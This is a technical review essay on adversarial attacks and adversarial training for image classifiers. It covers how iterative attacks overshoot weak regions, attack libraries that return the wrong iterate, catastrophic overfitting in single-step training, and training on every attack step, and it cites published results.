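*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) makes the usual argument for iterative attacks, which is that a single iteration may not give exactly the right direction when the model is non-linear. This argument doesn't cover what happens to inputs that already fool the model. A one-dimensional example can show this.

Let $z$ be the position of an input along a line, starting at 0, and let the margin be

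$$g(z) = (z - 0.3)(z - 0.7).$$

The model is wrong only between 0.3 and 0.7, where $g$ is negative. The slope is $2z - 1$, so an attack meant to lower the margin moves right when $z$ is below 0.5 and left when it is above. We assume a budget of 1, so clipping has no effect.

| After step | Steps of 0.4: position | Margin | Steps of 0.1: position | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
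| 1 | 0.4 | −0.03 (fooled) | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.03 (fooled) | 0.3 | 0 (on the boundary) |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.03 (fooled) |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.03 (fooled) | 0.5 | −0.04 (fooled) |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.04 (fooled) |

With steps of 0.4, the attack jumps into the weak region, overshoots it, and jumps back in, repeating this cycle forever. It succeeds only if the attacker stops after an odd number of steps. If the attacker stops after an even number, checking only the final iterate misses the earlier successes. With steps of 0.1, the attack enters the region at step 4 and settles at 0.5, where the slope is zero.

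Small steps are not always better. If the margin dipped without reaching zero, rose, and then fell below zero further out, small steps would settle in the first dip, while a large step might jump over it.

The example also shows that FGSM can succeed with a small budget and fail with a larger one, since it succeeds with a budget of 0.5 and fails with a budget of 0.8 or 1. This can't happen with a flat boundary between two classes, where if FGSM fools the model at 4/255, it also fools it at 8/255. With either kind of boundary, success with a large perturbation doesn't guarantee success with a smaller one.

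A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a model's accuracy under the worst possible attack can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows. If an attack succeeds less often at a larger budget, it has failed to find a perturbation that it was allowed to use.

Real attacks miss such points too. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. PGD with a limit of 1.25 and 10,000 random restarts reduced accuracy to 30.2%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, reduced it to 21.2% with perturbations no longer than 1.0. So for at least 9% of the images, PGD missed a fooling perturbation shorter than its limit. Its step size was a quarter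 of the limit, so it may have stepped over the nearer region, but we can't tell from the accuracies whether it did or whether it never moved toward that region.

When images have thousands of pixel values, a curved boundary can also lead an attack past several weak regions, perhaps with different wrong labels. A defender who kept every iterate would then have examples from regions that the final iterate is no longer in. This is the best geometric reason to expect training on intermediate iterates to help, but it applies only if the attack's path bends.

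### The search-space picture

In a 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues instead draw an input with only two values, so that the perturbation budget is a square around the clean input. A perfect attacker could search the whole square. FGSM can reach only the corners and parts of the edge, because it uses the whole budget in one step. BIM can reach a grid of points spread over the square, and smaller steps make the grid finer. Liu and colleagues conclude that BIM imitates the perfect attacker best.

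If BIM takes four steps of a quarter of the budget and neither gradient entry is ever exactly zero, each of the two values moves up or down by one unit at every step. There are 4 possible positions after one step, 9 after two, 16 after three and 25 after four. The positions from step 3 never coincide with those from step 4, because an odd number of unit steps can't end where an even number does. Together, the iterates from all four steps have 41 possible positions, compared with 25 for the final iterate alone.

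However, these are positions that BIM could reach on some model. For a given image and model, it visits only four of them. If the model has two classes and a flat boundary, those four lie on a straight line to a corner, and the last is the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. BIM can reach the rest of the grid only if some gradient entries change sign between steps. The advantage in the picture therefore depends on these sign changes, which are missing from the accompanying text.

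Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues come closer to the non-linearity argument without making it. They describe FGSM in their 2020 paper as relying on a linear approximation of the loss. They write in their 2019 paper that smaller steps let the attacker better observe the network's "decision hyperplane", which can then guide stronger attacks. But a hyperplane is literally flat, and smaller steps would teach an attacker nothing more about a flat boundary.

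### How curved real networks are

Many image classifiers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero inside the network. Croce and colleagues explain that such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and that its outputs are exactly linear within each one. The decision boundary is continuous from one region to the next but can change angle where they meet. For an attack that stayed inside one region, the boundary would be flat, as in the derivation above. On a traffic-sign dataset, Croce and colleagues found single regions wide enough to contain images that look quite different, although the number of regions is enormous. The effect on an attack depends on how much the gradient changes along its path.

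Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the curvature of the loss. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away, and used such differences to estimate the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Large eigenvalues mean that the loss bends sharply in some direction. They then trained a ResNet-18, already trained on clean images, for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. The curvature, averaged over 100 test images, was much lower afterwards on both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. Before the extra training, the loss bent strongly in only a few of the 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image.

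Attack results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255, changed as the linear derivation would predict:

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On a linear two-class model, an attack that uses one gradient would work as well as one that uses twenty. On the original network, the twenty-gradient attack lowers accuracy by 38 points more than the one-gradient attack, but the gap is only 4 points after fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that robust models are, paradoxically, easier to fool in one sense, because simple attacks work almost as well on them as elaborate ones. Liu and colleagues similarly found that dividing the budget into more than about five steps adds little, which they attribute to the tractable shape of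 the loss.

Curvature can also bring failure closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to change the label, $g$ the gradient and $\nu \ge 0$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Euclidean length of the smallest fooling perturbation $r^*$ is then at least

$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

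As ν approaches zero, the bound becomes $c/\|g\|$, the distance for a linear loss. With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 1$, the bound is 1 in that limit and 0.5 when ν = 4. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between those two directions averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, while two random directions would give about 0.02. If the loss curves upward along the attack's path, the attack can therefore succeed in fewer steps than expected from the first gradient.

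Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it by training networks with a penalty on changes in the gradient and no adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. This is good evidence that reducing curvature accounts for much of the robustness, though the penalty may also have changed the slope.

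### Curvature that hides failure

A surface can also bend so much that attacks fail to make progress. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how badly the first gradient predicts the loss anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

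A value of zero means the loss is exactly linear over the whole allowed region. CIFAR-10 networks were trained on the final iterates of PGD attacks of different lengths, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested with a much stronger attack.

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
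| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

With the usual loss, an error of 10 means that the linear prediction of the correct label's probability is off by a factor of about 22,000, while an error of 0.1 means a factor of about 1.1. The networks trained with one or two steps had jagged loss surfaces, on which a short attack fails to find fooling perturbations, although they existed for every image.

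Qin and colleagues then penalised γ directly. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with this penalty, using only two steps to find the worst violation, kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a network trained with two-step adversarial training had 0% accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, the full method reached 47.0% with two steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with thirty steps.

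Slope matters as well as curvature, because the distance to a flat boundary is the margin divided by the total weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the gradients of standard and adversarially trained ImageNet models. The sum of absolute gradient entries averaged 3,892 for a standard Swin-B and 37 for the robust version, so the first step of an attack should raise the robust model's loss about a hundredth as much. For the robust model, the average was 76 on images where a ten-step attack succeeded and 11 on the others. Some of that difference may reflect confidence, since the gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the model's confidence in the right label rises, regardless of the weights.

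Penalizing the slope only at clean images gave a Swin Transformer 51.58% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that this method depends on smooth activation functions. It worked on a ResNet-50 after they replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative, but with ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness barely improved.

Slope may also explain why Durgule found that, early in the attack, gradients turned more on the network trained at the larger budget. How far a gradient turns depends on the curvature relative to the slope. If training has made the slope very small, even slight curvature can turn the gradient by a large angle.

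### Measuring the boundary itself

The curvature of the loss is only indirect evidence about the shape of the boundary. A linear classifier with the usual loss has a flat boundary, but its loss still curves because the loss rises slowly while the model is confidently right and faster once the model is wrong. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measure the boundary directly, as the set of points where two classes have equal scores. At each point, they compute the principal curvatures, which describe how the boundary bends in different directions along its surface.

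They measured curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 test images for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images. For the normally trained network, the nearby boundary tended to curve away from the image on average, though at every point it curved towards the image in some directions and away in others. It curved more in the directions where it was closest to the image than in random ones, so an attacker encounters more curvature than random sampling would suggest. The pattern held for a larger network and for MNIST. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), which estimates boundary curvature from a model's decisions alone, also reports a connection between curvature and robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

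For 100 images, Paiton and colleagues also searched for fifty mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 in any of the first ten directions fooled the normally trained network on every image. The adversarially trained network still had 65% accuracy at that length in the first direction and 87% in the tenth. Between these directions, the distance to the boundary mostly changed smoothly. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, and reject the older ideas that they are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

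An attack that changes direction can therefore succeed in many other places, but many of them may belong to the same region, which would make its successive iterates less varied than their directions suggest. The measurements stop at the boundary, so they don't show how far each region extends beyond it or how easily a large step could pass all the way through the region.

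## When an earlier or smaller perturbation works and the final one does not

When the decision boundary is curved, an attack can enter a region where the model misclassifies inputs and then leave it, as the one-dimensional example showed with steps of 0.4. Researchers have also documented this on real models. Attacks on defences with noisy loss surfaces sometimes fool the model at an earlier step but not at the last one. Models trained on single-step attacks can classify an image correctly at the full FGSM perturbation but misclassify it at a fraction of that perturbation.

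### Attack software that returned the wrong iterate

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways in which a gradient-based attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. One is an implementation error in many attack programs, which return the last iterate even when only an earlier one fooled the model. The researchers detect this with an indicator called *silent success*, which equals 1 for an input if the last iterate fails to fool the model but an earlier one succeeded, and 0 otherwise.

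Pintor and colleagues found the error in the PGD code of the four most-used attack libraries of the time: CleverHans (version 4.0.0), ART (1.11.0), Foolbox (3.3.3) and Torchattacks (3.2.6). Later releases may behave differently. Users can check a release by recording the model's prediction at every step and comparing it with the prediction on the returned image. The error can only make a defence look stronger than it is, because an image can count as robust even though the attack fooled the model at an earlier step. They therefore want researchers to retest every defence evaluated with this code.

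The fix is to return the iterate that fools the model with the loss most favourable to the attacker. A small wrapper around an existing attack can keep track of this iterate and needs only one extra forward pass, on the final iterate.

APGD, the step-halving version of PGD in AutoAttack, has a similar rule. It stores the iterate with the highest loss so far, goes back to it whenever it halves the step size, and returns it at the end, so a bad step late in the attack can't undo an earlier gain in loss.

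The iterate with the highest loss does not always fool the model. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.45 and 0.15. It is wrong, and its loss is 0.92. If a later iterate changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the loss rises to 1.02 but the model is right again. An attack program therefore has to check the predicted label as well as the loss to keep every success.

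Pintor and colleagues also found a related problem in AutoAttack, which returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless if the attacker computes the perturbation on the model being tested. In a transfer attack, however, the attacker computes it on a substitute model and then tries it on the target, so returning the original image discards a perturbed one that might have fooled the target.

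### How often attacks lose a success

The indicator fired on some models but never on others. The percentages below are shares of all inputs tested (100 for each image model and 100 for MalConv).

| Model | Attack | Still correct at the final iterate | Silent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide-ResNet | PGD, 100 steps | 0% | none |
| Adversarially trained network | PGD, 100 steps | 48% | none |
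| k-winners-take-all | PGD, 50 steps | 67% | 23% |
| Random input transformations | PGD, 10 steps | 32% | 33% |
| MalConv, a Windows malware detector | Changes to the program's structure | 26% | 12% |
| Linear Android malware detector | Up to 5 added objects | 58% | none |

On the ordinary network, the final iterate fooled the model every time, so there were no cases where only an earlier iterate worked. The adversarially trained network is a better test, because the final iterate failed to fool it on 48 images. No earlier iterate had fooled it on any of those images, even though the attack's steps were almost as long as the whole budget, which should have made overshooting easy. But 48 images is a small sample. If an earlier iterate worked on 5% of such images, a test of this size would still find no cases about one time in twelve.

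The linear detector had no silent successes either, as the derivation for a flat boundary predicts.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs those are, so the loss changes erratically and its gradient is unreliable. The input-transformation defence applies a random geometric transformation to each image before classifying it, so the loss for the same image changes from one query to the next. The original attacks on the other five defences that Pintor and colleagues examined did not trigger the indicator, though most of those attacks failed for other reasons.

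Pintor and colleagues fixed the attacks on both of these defences by making three changes at once. They returned the best iterate, ran more steps, and averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the input to get a steadier gradient. Accuracy fell from 67% to 9% on k-winners-take-all and from 32% to 0% on input transformations. They don't report the effect of returning the best iterate alone, but it can be calculated from the indicator for k-winners-take-all. Of the 67 images that counted as robust, 23 had already fooled the model at an earlier step, so this change alone would have lowered accuracy to 44%. The other two changes account for the remaining 35 points. By the same calculation, returning the best iterate against MalConv would have lowered the share of malware still detected from 26% to 14%.

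The calculation does not work for input transformations, where silent success (33%) is more common than survival (32%). Every silent success should also be a survivor, so the two figures must come from different random draws or slightly different counts. Randomness also inflates the indicator. If a random transformation makes the model misclassify each iterate one time in ten, and the draws are independent, at least one of ten iterates will fool it about 65% of the time. The "best" iterate may have fooled the model only because of the transformation drawn for that query, and the model may classify it correctly on the next one. A fair test would query the returned image many times.

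Pintor and colleagues tried two versions of APGD, and the results fit this reading. The indicator never fired on k-winners-take-all, which involves no randomness, but it still fired on 3% and 5% of images with input transformations.

### A weak interval inside the budget

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that Wong and colleagues found in single-step training, also leaves models vulnerable to perturbations smaller than the full one, but here the training method causes the vulnerability. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) examines the region between the clean image and the fully perturbed one to find out why the collapse happens.

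One experiment trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a budget of 8/255, using Wong and colleagues' method of one gradient step from a random start. Within a few hundred batches in epoch 71, the model's accuracy under seven-step PGD dropped towards zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rose. PGD's perturbations also became smaller on average, and the squared length of the loss gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. PGD was apparently fooling the model with perturbations well inside the budget.

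Plots of the loss confirmed this. Along the line from a clean image to its FGSM example, the collapsed model classified both ends correctly but misclassified points in between. Suppose the model misclassifies an image when the perturbation along this line is between 2/255 and 5/255. FGSM with the full budget of 8/255 steps past this range and fails, while FGSM with a budget of 4/255 lands inside it and fools the model, as a multi-step attack can too.

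Kim and colleagues call this *decision boundary distortion* and measure it with a ratio. Let $x_k = x + k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ be the point a fraction $k$ of the way along the FGSM perturbation. Then

$$d = \frac{\text{images correct at } k=0 \text{ and } k=1 \text{ but wrong for some } 0<k<1}{\text{images correct at } k=0 \text{ and } k=1}$$

They estimated it by testing 100 points along each line. In the single-step run, the distortion $d$ first rose above zero around epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell sharply. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45 and the model regained its robustness. Just after epoch 70, the distortion returned and the model lost its robustness for good. Models trained with two-step PGD, or with a seven-step method called TRADES, had zero distortion throughout.

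FGSM training lowers the loss only at points a full step from the image. A flexible network can do this by bending the loss surface near those points, and the loss can still rise closer to the image. Once the surface has bent, a smaller step in the same direction raises the loss more than the full step does. The training examples become easy, and the model stops learning from them.

Several other groups found the same pattern. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) observed that small perturbations become stronger than large ones after the collapse, and suggested that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed training points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots a similar weak interval for an FGSM-trained model.

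*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a way to detect the collapse. Its attack is an alternative to PGD whose perturbations don't have to end at the edge of the budget. During FGSM training, these perturbations were large when the model was most robust, around epoch 15, and shrank as the collapse began, around epoch 23. They shrank even with a two-step version of the attack, although that version fooled the model on only 16% of images.

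### Training on the smallest fraction that fools the model

If the weak interval comes from training only at full distance, then training inside it should remove it. Kim and colleagues' remedy computes the usual single-step perturbation $\delta$ and then tests the model at $c$ evenly spaced points along it:

$$x + \tfrac{1}{c}\delta,\quad x + \tfrac{2}{c}\delta,\quad \ldots,\quad x + \delta$$

The model trains on the nearest of these points that it gets wrong. If it gets them all right, it trains on $x + \delta$, and if it already gets the unperturbed image wrong, it trains on that. Early in training, the model is wrong about nearly everything, so most of its examples are unperturbed. The perturbations grow as it improves.

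This looks like a schedule that gradually raises the perturbation budget, so Kim and colleagues tested such a schedule separately. They ran ordinary single-step training and, in each epoch, perturbed every image by the average size their own method had used in that epoch. Training still collapsed, which suggests that choosing a distance for each image matters.

The checks need only forward passes. If a forward and a backward pass each count as one unit, an update with $c$ checks takes $c + 4$ units, compared with six for two-step PGD training. In practice, the method was slightly faster than two-step training even with four checks, probably because the checks don't store anything for a backward pass.

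The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over three runs. The PGD attack had 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2 checks | 86.8% | 48.3% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, 3 checks | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
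| Kim and colleagues, 4 checks | 87.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 4.4 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

Checking a few fractions prevented the collapse, and a fourth check added nothing. Compared with two-step PGD training, three checks gave about 1 point more clean accuracy and 2.5 points less robustness under AutoAttack. Results varied by about 2 points between runs, so this difference is not very reliable. Seven-step training was clearly more robust but took nearly three times the computing time. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs with more classes, three checks gave 49.6% clean accuracy and 7.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.3% and 10.3% for two-step training.

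Kim and colleagues also emphasise their model's nearly 100% accuracy under seven-step PGD, which they measured on training images. The 33.9% in the table is for test images under a stronger attack, so the model had largely memorised how to resist attacks on its training images.

### Adding noise instead of checking

Alternatives to Kim and colleagues' method include faster and more robust ones. Wong and colleagues' random start delays the collapse, but it fails with longer training, as in the experiment above, or with larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, trains the model to have similar gradients at a clean image and at a randomly shifted copy of it. This keeps the loss close to linear, so a weak interval is less likely to form. However, GradAlign requires differentiating through a gradient, which roughly triples the computation needed for single-step training.

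de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, simply used more noise. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

$$x' = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \text{each entry of } \eta \text{ drawn uniformly from } [-k, k]$$

with $k = 2\varepsilon$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$ by default. It doesn't clip the result to the budget, so at ε = 8/255 a value can move by as much as 24/255. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as a way of varying the training data and the gradient step as an attack on the noisy image. Clipping would remove part of the gradient step and make the example more like plain noise. In their tests, it also made the trained models less robust.

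They compared N-FGSM with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a short 30-epoch schedule for most of them. They trained and tested each model at the same budget, with the same kind of PGD attack as in the previous table. The second column counts forward-backward passes per weight update.

| Training method | Passes | Clean accuracy at 8/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 12/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
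| FGSM | 2 | 86.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Single step, random start | 2 | 84.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 89.0% | 33.0% | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 81.9% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 80.6% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 81.4% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 80.7% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

At 8/255, Kim and colleagues' method has the highest clean accuracy and, apart from plain FGSM, the lowest robustness. Training on the smallest perturbation that fools the model does less to protect it against larger ones. At 16/255, the method has almost no robustness. De Jorge and colleagues could not prevent collapse at large budgets even with twice as many checks.

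They also tried a much simpler method, multiplying the random-start perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1 without checking whether the result fools the model. This avoided the collapse at every budget they tested and gave more robust models than Kim and colleagues' checks on all three datasets. Training on points inside the budget therefore helps prevent the collapse, but it doesn't seem necessary to choose those points by whether they fool the model. Random scaling still gives up robustness for clean accuracy. On a larger network at 8/255, it gave 89.2% clean and 39.4% robust accuracy, compared with 81.6% and 49.5% for N-FGSM.

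N-FGSM is also evidence that fixed distance is not the whole cause. Its noise nearly cancels out along the gradient step, as PGD's random start does, so the average movement per value in that direction is almost always within a few per cent of ε. N-FGSM therefore hardly ever trains at half the distance in that direction, yet de Jorge and colleagues plot a nearly linear loss surface, much like GradAlign's, with no weak interval. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss but leave a full explanation to later work.

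The result also contradicts Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier argument that a random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation, which keeps it in a region where the loss is roughly linear. At a budget of 8/255, the typical (root-mean-square) change per value is about 7.1/255 with a random start and 8/255 with FGSM, which fits this argument. But with N-FGSM it is about 12.2/255, and training remains stable.

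The length of the gradient step matters more. With noise of up to 8/255, a step of 10/255 gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 12/255 caused a collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) links this to images with large gradients. In its tests on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by gradient size, models trained on those images collapsed first as the step increased. The paper proposes adapting the step size, which *SORA* (2026) treats as its own category of remedy, alongside adding randomness. One 2025 step-size method sets each image's step according to how closely the starting noise matches the gradient direction.

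Researchers disagree about whether Kim and colleagues' method works better when the training budget is larger than the test budget. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that it does, though the resulting model is less robust than one trained with the paper's own method. De Jorge and colleagues tested at 8/255 and found that robust accuracy fell from 33.0% to 27.4% when they raised the training budget to 12/255. The two groups may have used different training schedules.

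### Recent explanations of the collapse

A weak interval describes the collapsed model but doesn't explain why training reaches that state so suddenly or fails to recover. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied the model's weights by retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saving both the current weights and a running average of recent weights every 100 batches.

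Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44–46% under PGD throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the model lost 69–77% of its robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to prevent or reverse the collapse.

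This fits well with the weak interval. The loss in FGSM training depends only on points a full step away, so a weight change can damage the model at half a step while barely changing the loss. Pan explains why the damage persists, and Kim and colleagues identify which inputs it affects.

In Pan's measurements, a collapsed model also resisted some small perturbations. Its accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255, while the ten-step attack broke it. The gradient had become a poor guide to the model's weak regions, so the short attack mostly missed them. A defender who checked only the first few iterates would have concluded that the model was becoming more robust.

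His remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops too far below its best value. He combined this with a training method that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images similar. With the reset, the share of that method's CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed fell from half to zero, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Resetting doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the weights drift steadily in one direction and eventually the average drifts too.

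*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which the collapsed model treats the FGSM perturbation as a backdoor trigger and predicts the label from it. A backdoored model has learned to give a particular answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input.

Kim and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Their collapsed model classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but only 84.5% of clean ones. When they attacked only the images that the model already classified correctly, accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 84.4%. The perturbation therefore made almost none of the correct answers wrong, and it corrected many of the wrong ones. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the pattern can carry information about that label. A smaller version of the pattern might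 be too faint to work as a trigger but still large enough to disturb the image, which would produce a weak interval. This last step is a conjecture, and the explanation is compatible with Pan's.

### Why multi-step training is different

Attacks that succeed at an earlier step but fail at the final one mainly affect tests of defences with noisy gradients, while weak intervals mainly affect single-step training. Neither problem is good evidence for adding earlier iterates to training that already uses the final iterates of seven or ten small steps. The adversarially trained network in Pintor and colleagues' audit had no silent successes, and Kim and colleagues found no distortion in the models they trained with multi-step attacks at 8/255.

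This is plausibly because an attack with steps of 2/255 computes gradients inside the budget, so it can find a weak region that FGSM would jump over. If the gradient there keeps the attack in the region, the final iterate fools the model and training corrects the weakness. The intermediate iterates therefore affect the result even though the model never trains on them.

This protection depends on the steps being short. In de Jorge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM training was stable with a step of 6/255 and collapsed at 8/255. Two-step PGD training, in which each step is half the budget, was stable with steps of 6/255 and became unreliable at 7/255 and 8/255. On a dataset of house numbers, both methods began to fail at steps of about 4/255. Two-step training therefore seems to fail at about the same step length as one-step training. Ten-step training with steps of 2/255 never collapsed,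 even at a budget of 16/255.

Higher clean accuracy is still a reason to use smaller perturbations. In de Jorge and colleagues' comparison, Kim and colleagues' method had 8 points higher clean accuracy than ten-step PGD training but 18 points lower robustness. Researchers who stop multi-step attacks near the decision boundary are trying to gain clean accuracy while losing less robustness.

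## Training image classifiers on every step of the attack

A multi-step attack computes a gradient at each step, so a defender can also update the model at each step with little extra computation. This method, *every-step training*, is attractive mainly because it is fast. It also changes the training objective.

### An average in place of a maximum

If the model stays fixed during a $K$-step attack, final-step training lowers the loss at $x_K$, which stands in for the worst-case loss. Every-step training lowers the average on the left:

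$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} L(\theta, x_t, y) \;\le\; \max_{1\le t\le K} L(\theta, x_t, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Every iterate lies within the budget, so the average loss across iterates is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The final iterate's loss is also a lower bound, but usually a much closer one. Lowering a loose bound doesn't guarantee a lower worst-case loss, as these invented losses for a four-step attack show.

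| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a weight update | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.40 | 2.2 |
| After it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.15 | 2.6 |

Judged by the average, the update is an improvement. Judged by the final iterate, it makes the model worse.

Losses can't be negative, so the largest loss over $K$ steps is at most $K$ times the average. If the average over four steps falls to 0.1, no iterate can have a loss above 0.4, so the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 67% at every step. The average is therefore a safe target for images on which the model can learn to resist the attack completely, but a poor one for images on which it has to accept some loss, and CIFAR-10 has many of those.

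The usual loss also gives harder iterates more weight than a plain average suggests, because its derivative with respect to the correct label's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of that label. In the second row of the table, the final iterate contributes about 43% of the total gradient on that score and the first contributes only 4%, whereas equal weighting would give each 25%.

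Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify training on the final iterate, gives another reason to prefer the maximum. If the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ moves too, but at a maximum the loss is level in every direction in which $\delta^*$ can move. The movement therefore barely changes the loss, and a defender can hold $\delta^*$ fixed when computing the weight gradient. At an intermediate iterate the loss is still rising, so the perturbation's movement does affect the loss, and a gradient computed with the perturbation held fixed leaves out that effect.

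A one-weight example shows the size of the error. Let

$$L(\theta, \delta) = \theta\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$$

with a budget large enough not to matter. The worst perturbation is $\delta^* = \theta$, and the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$. At $\theta = 2$ its slope is 2, which is also the weight gradient with $\delta$ held at 2. Now suppose that the attack always stops halfway, at $\delta = \theta/2$. The loss there is $3\theta^2/8$, with a slope of 1.5 at $\theta = 2$, but the weight gradient with $\delta$ held at 1 is only 1. Training halfway would thus underestimate even the slope of the halfway loss. With one weight, the direction is still right. With millions of weights, it may not be.

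These arguments assume that the weights stay fixed while the attack runs. Most methods that train on every step change the weights between steps, so each step attacks a slightly different model. Measurements of how early a fixed model fails therefore don't apply directly to the images these methods produce.

### Repeating a batch

"Free" training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, works on one small batch of images at a time and repeats it $m$ times. Each repeat has four parts:

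1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to the images and run them through the network.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together.
3. Update the weights.
4. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to $\delta$, and clip $\delta$ to the budget.

After $m$ repeats, training moves to the next batch and keeps $\delta$ as the starting point. Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the total computation about the same as in ordinary training.

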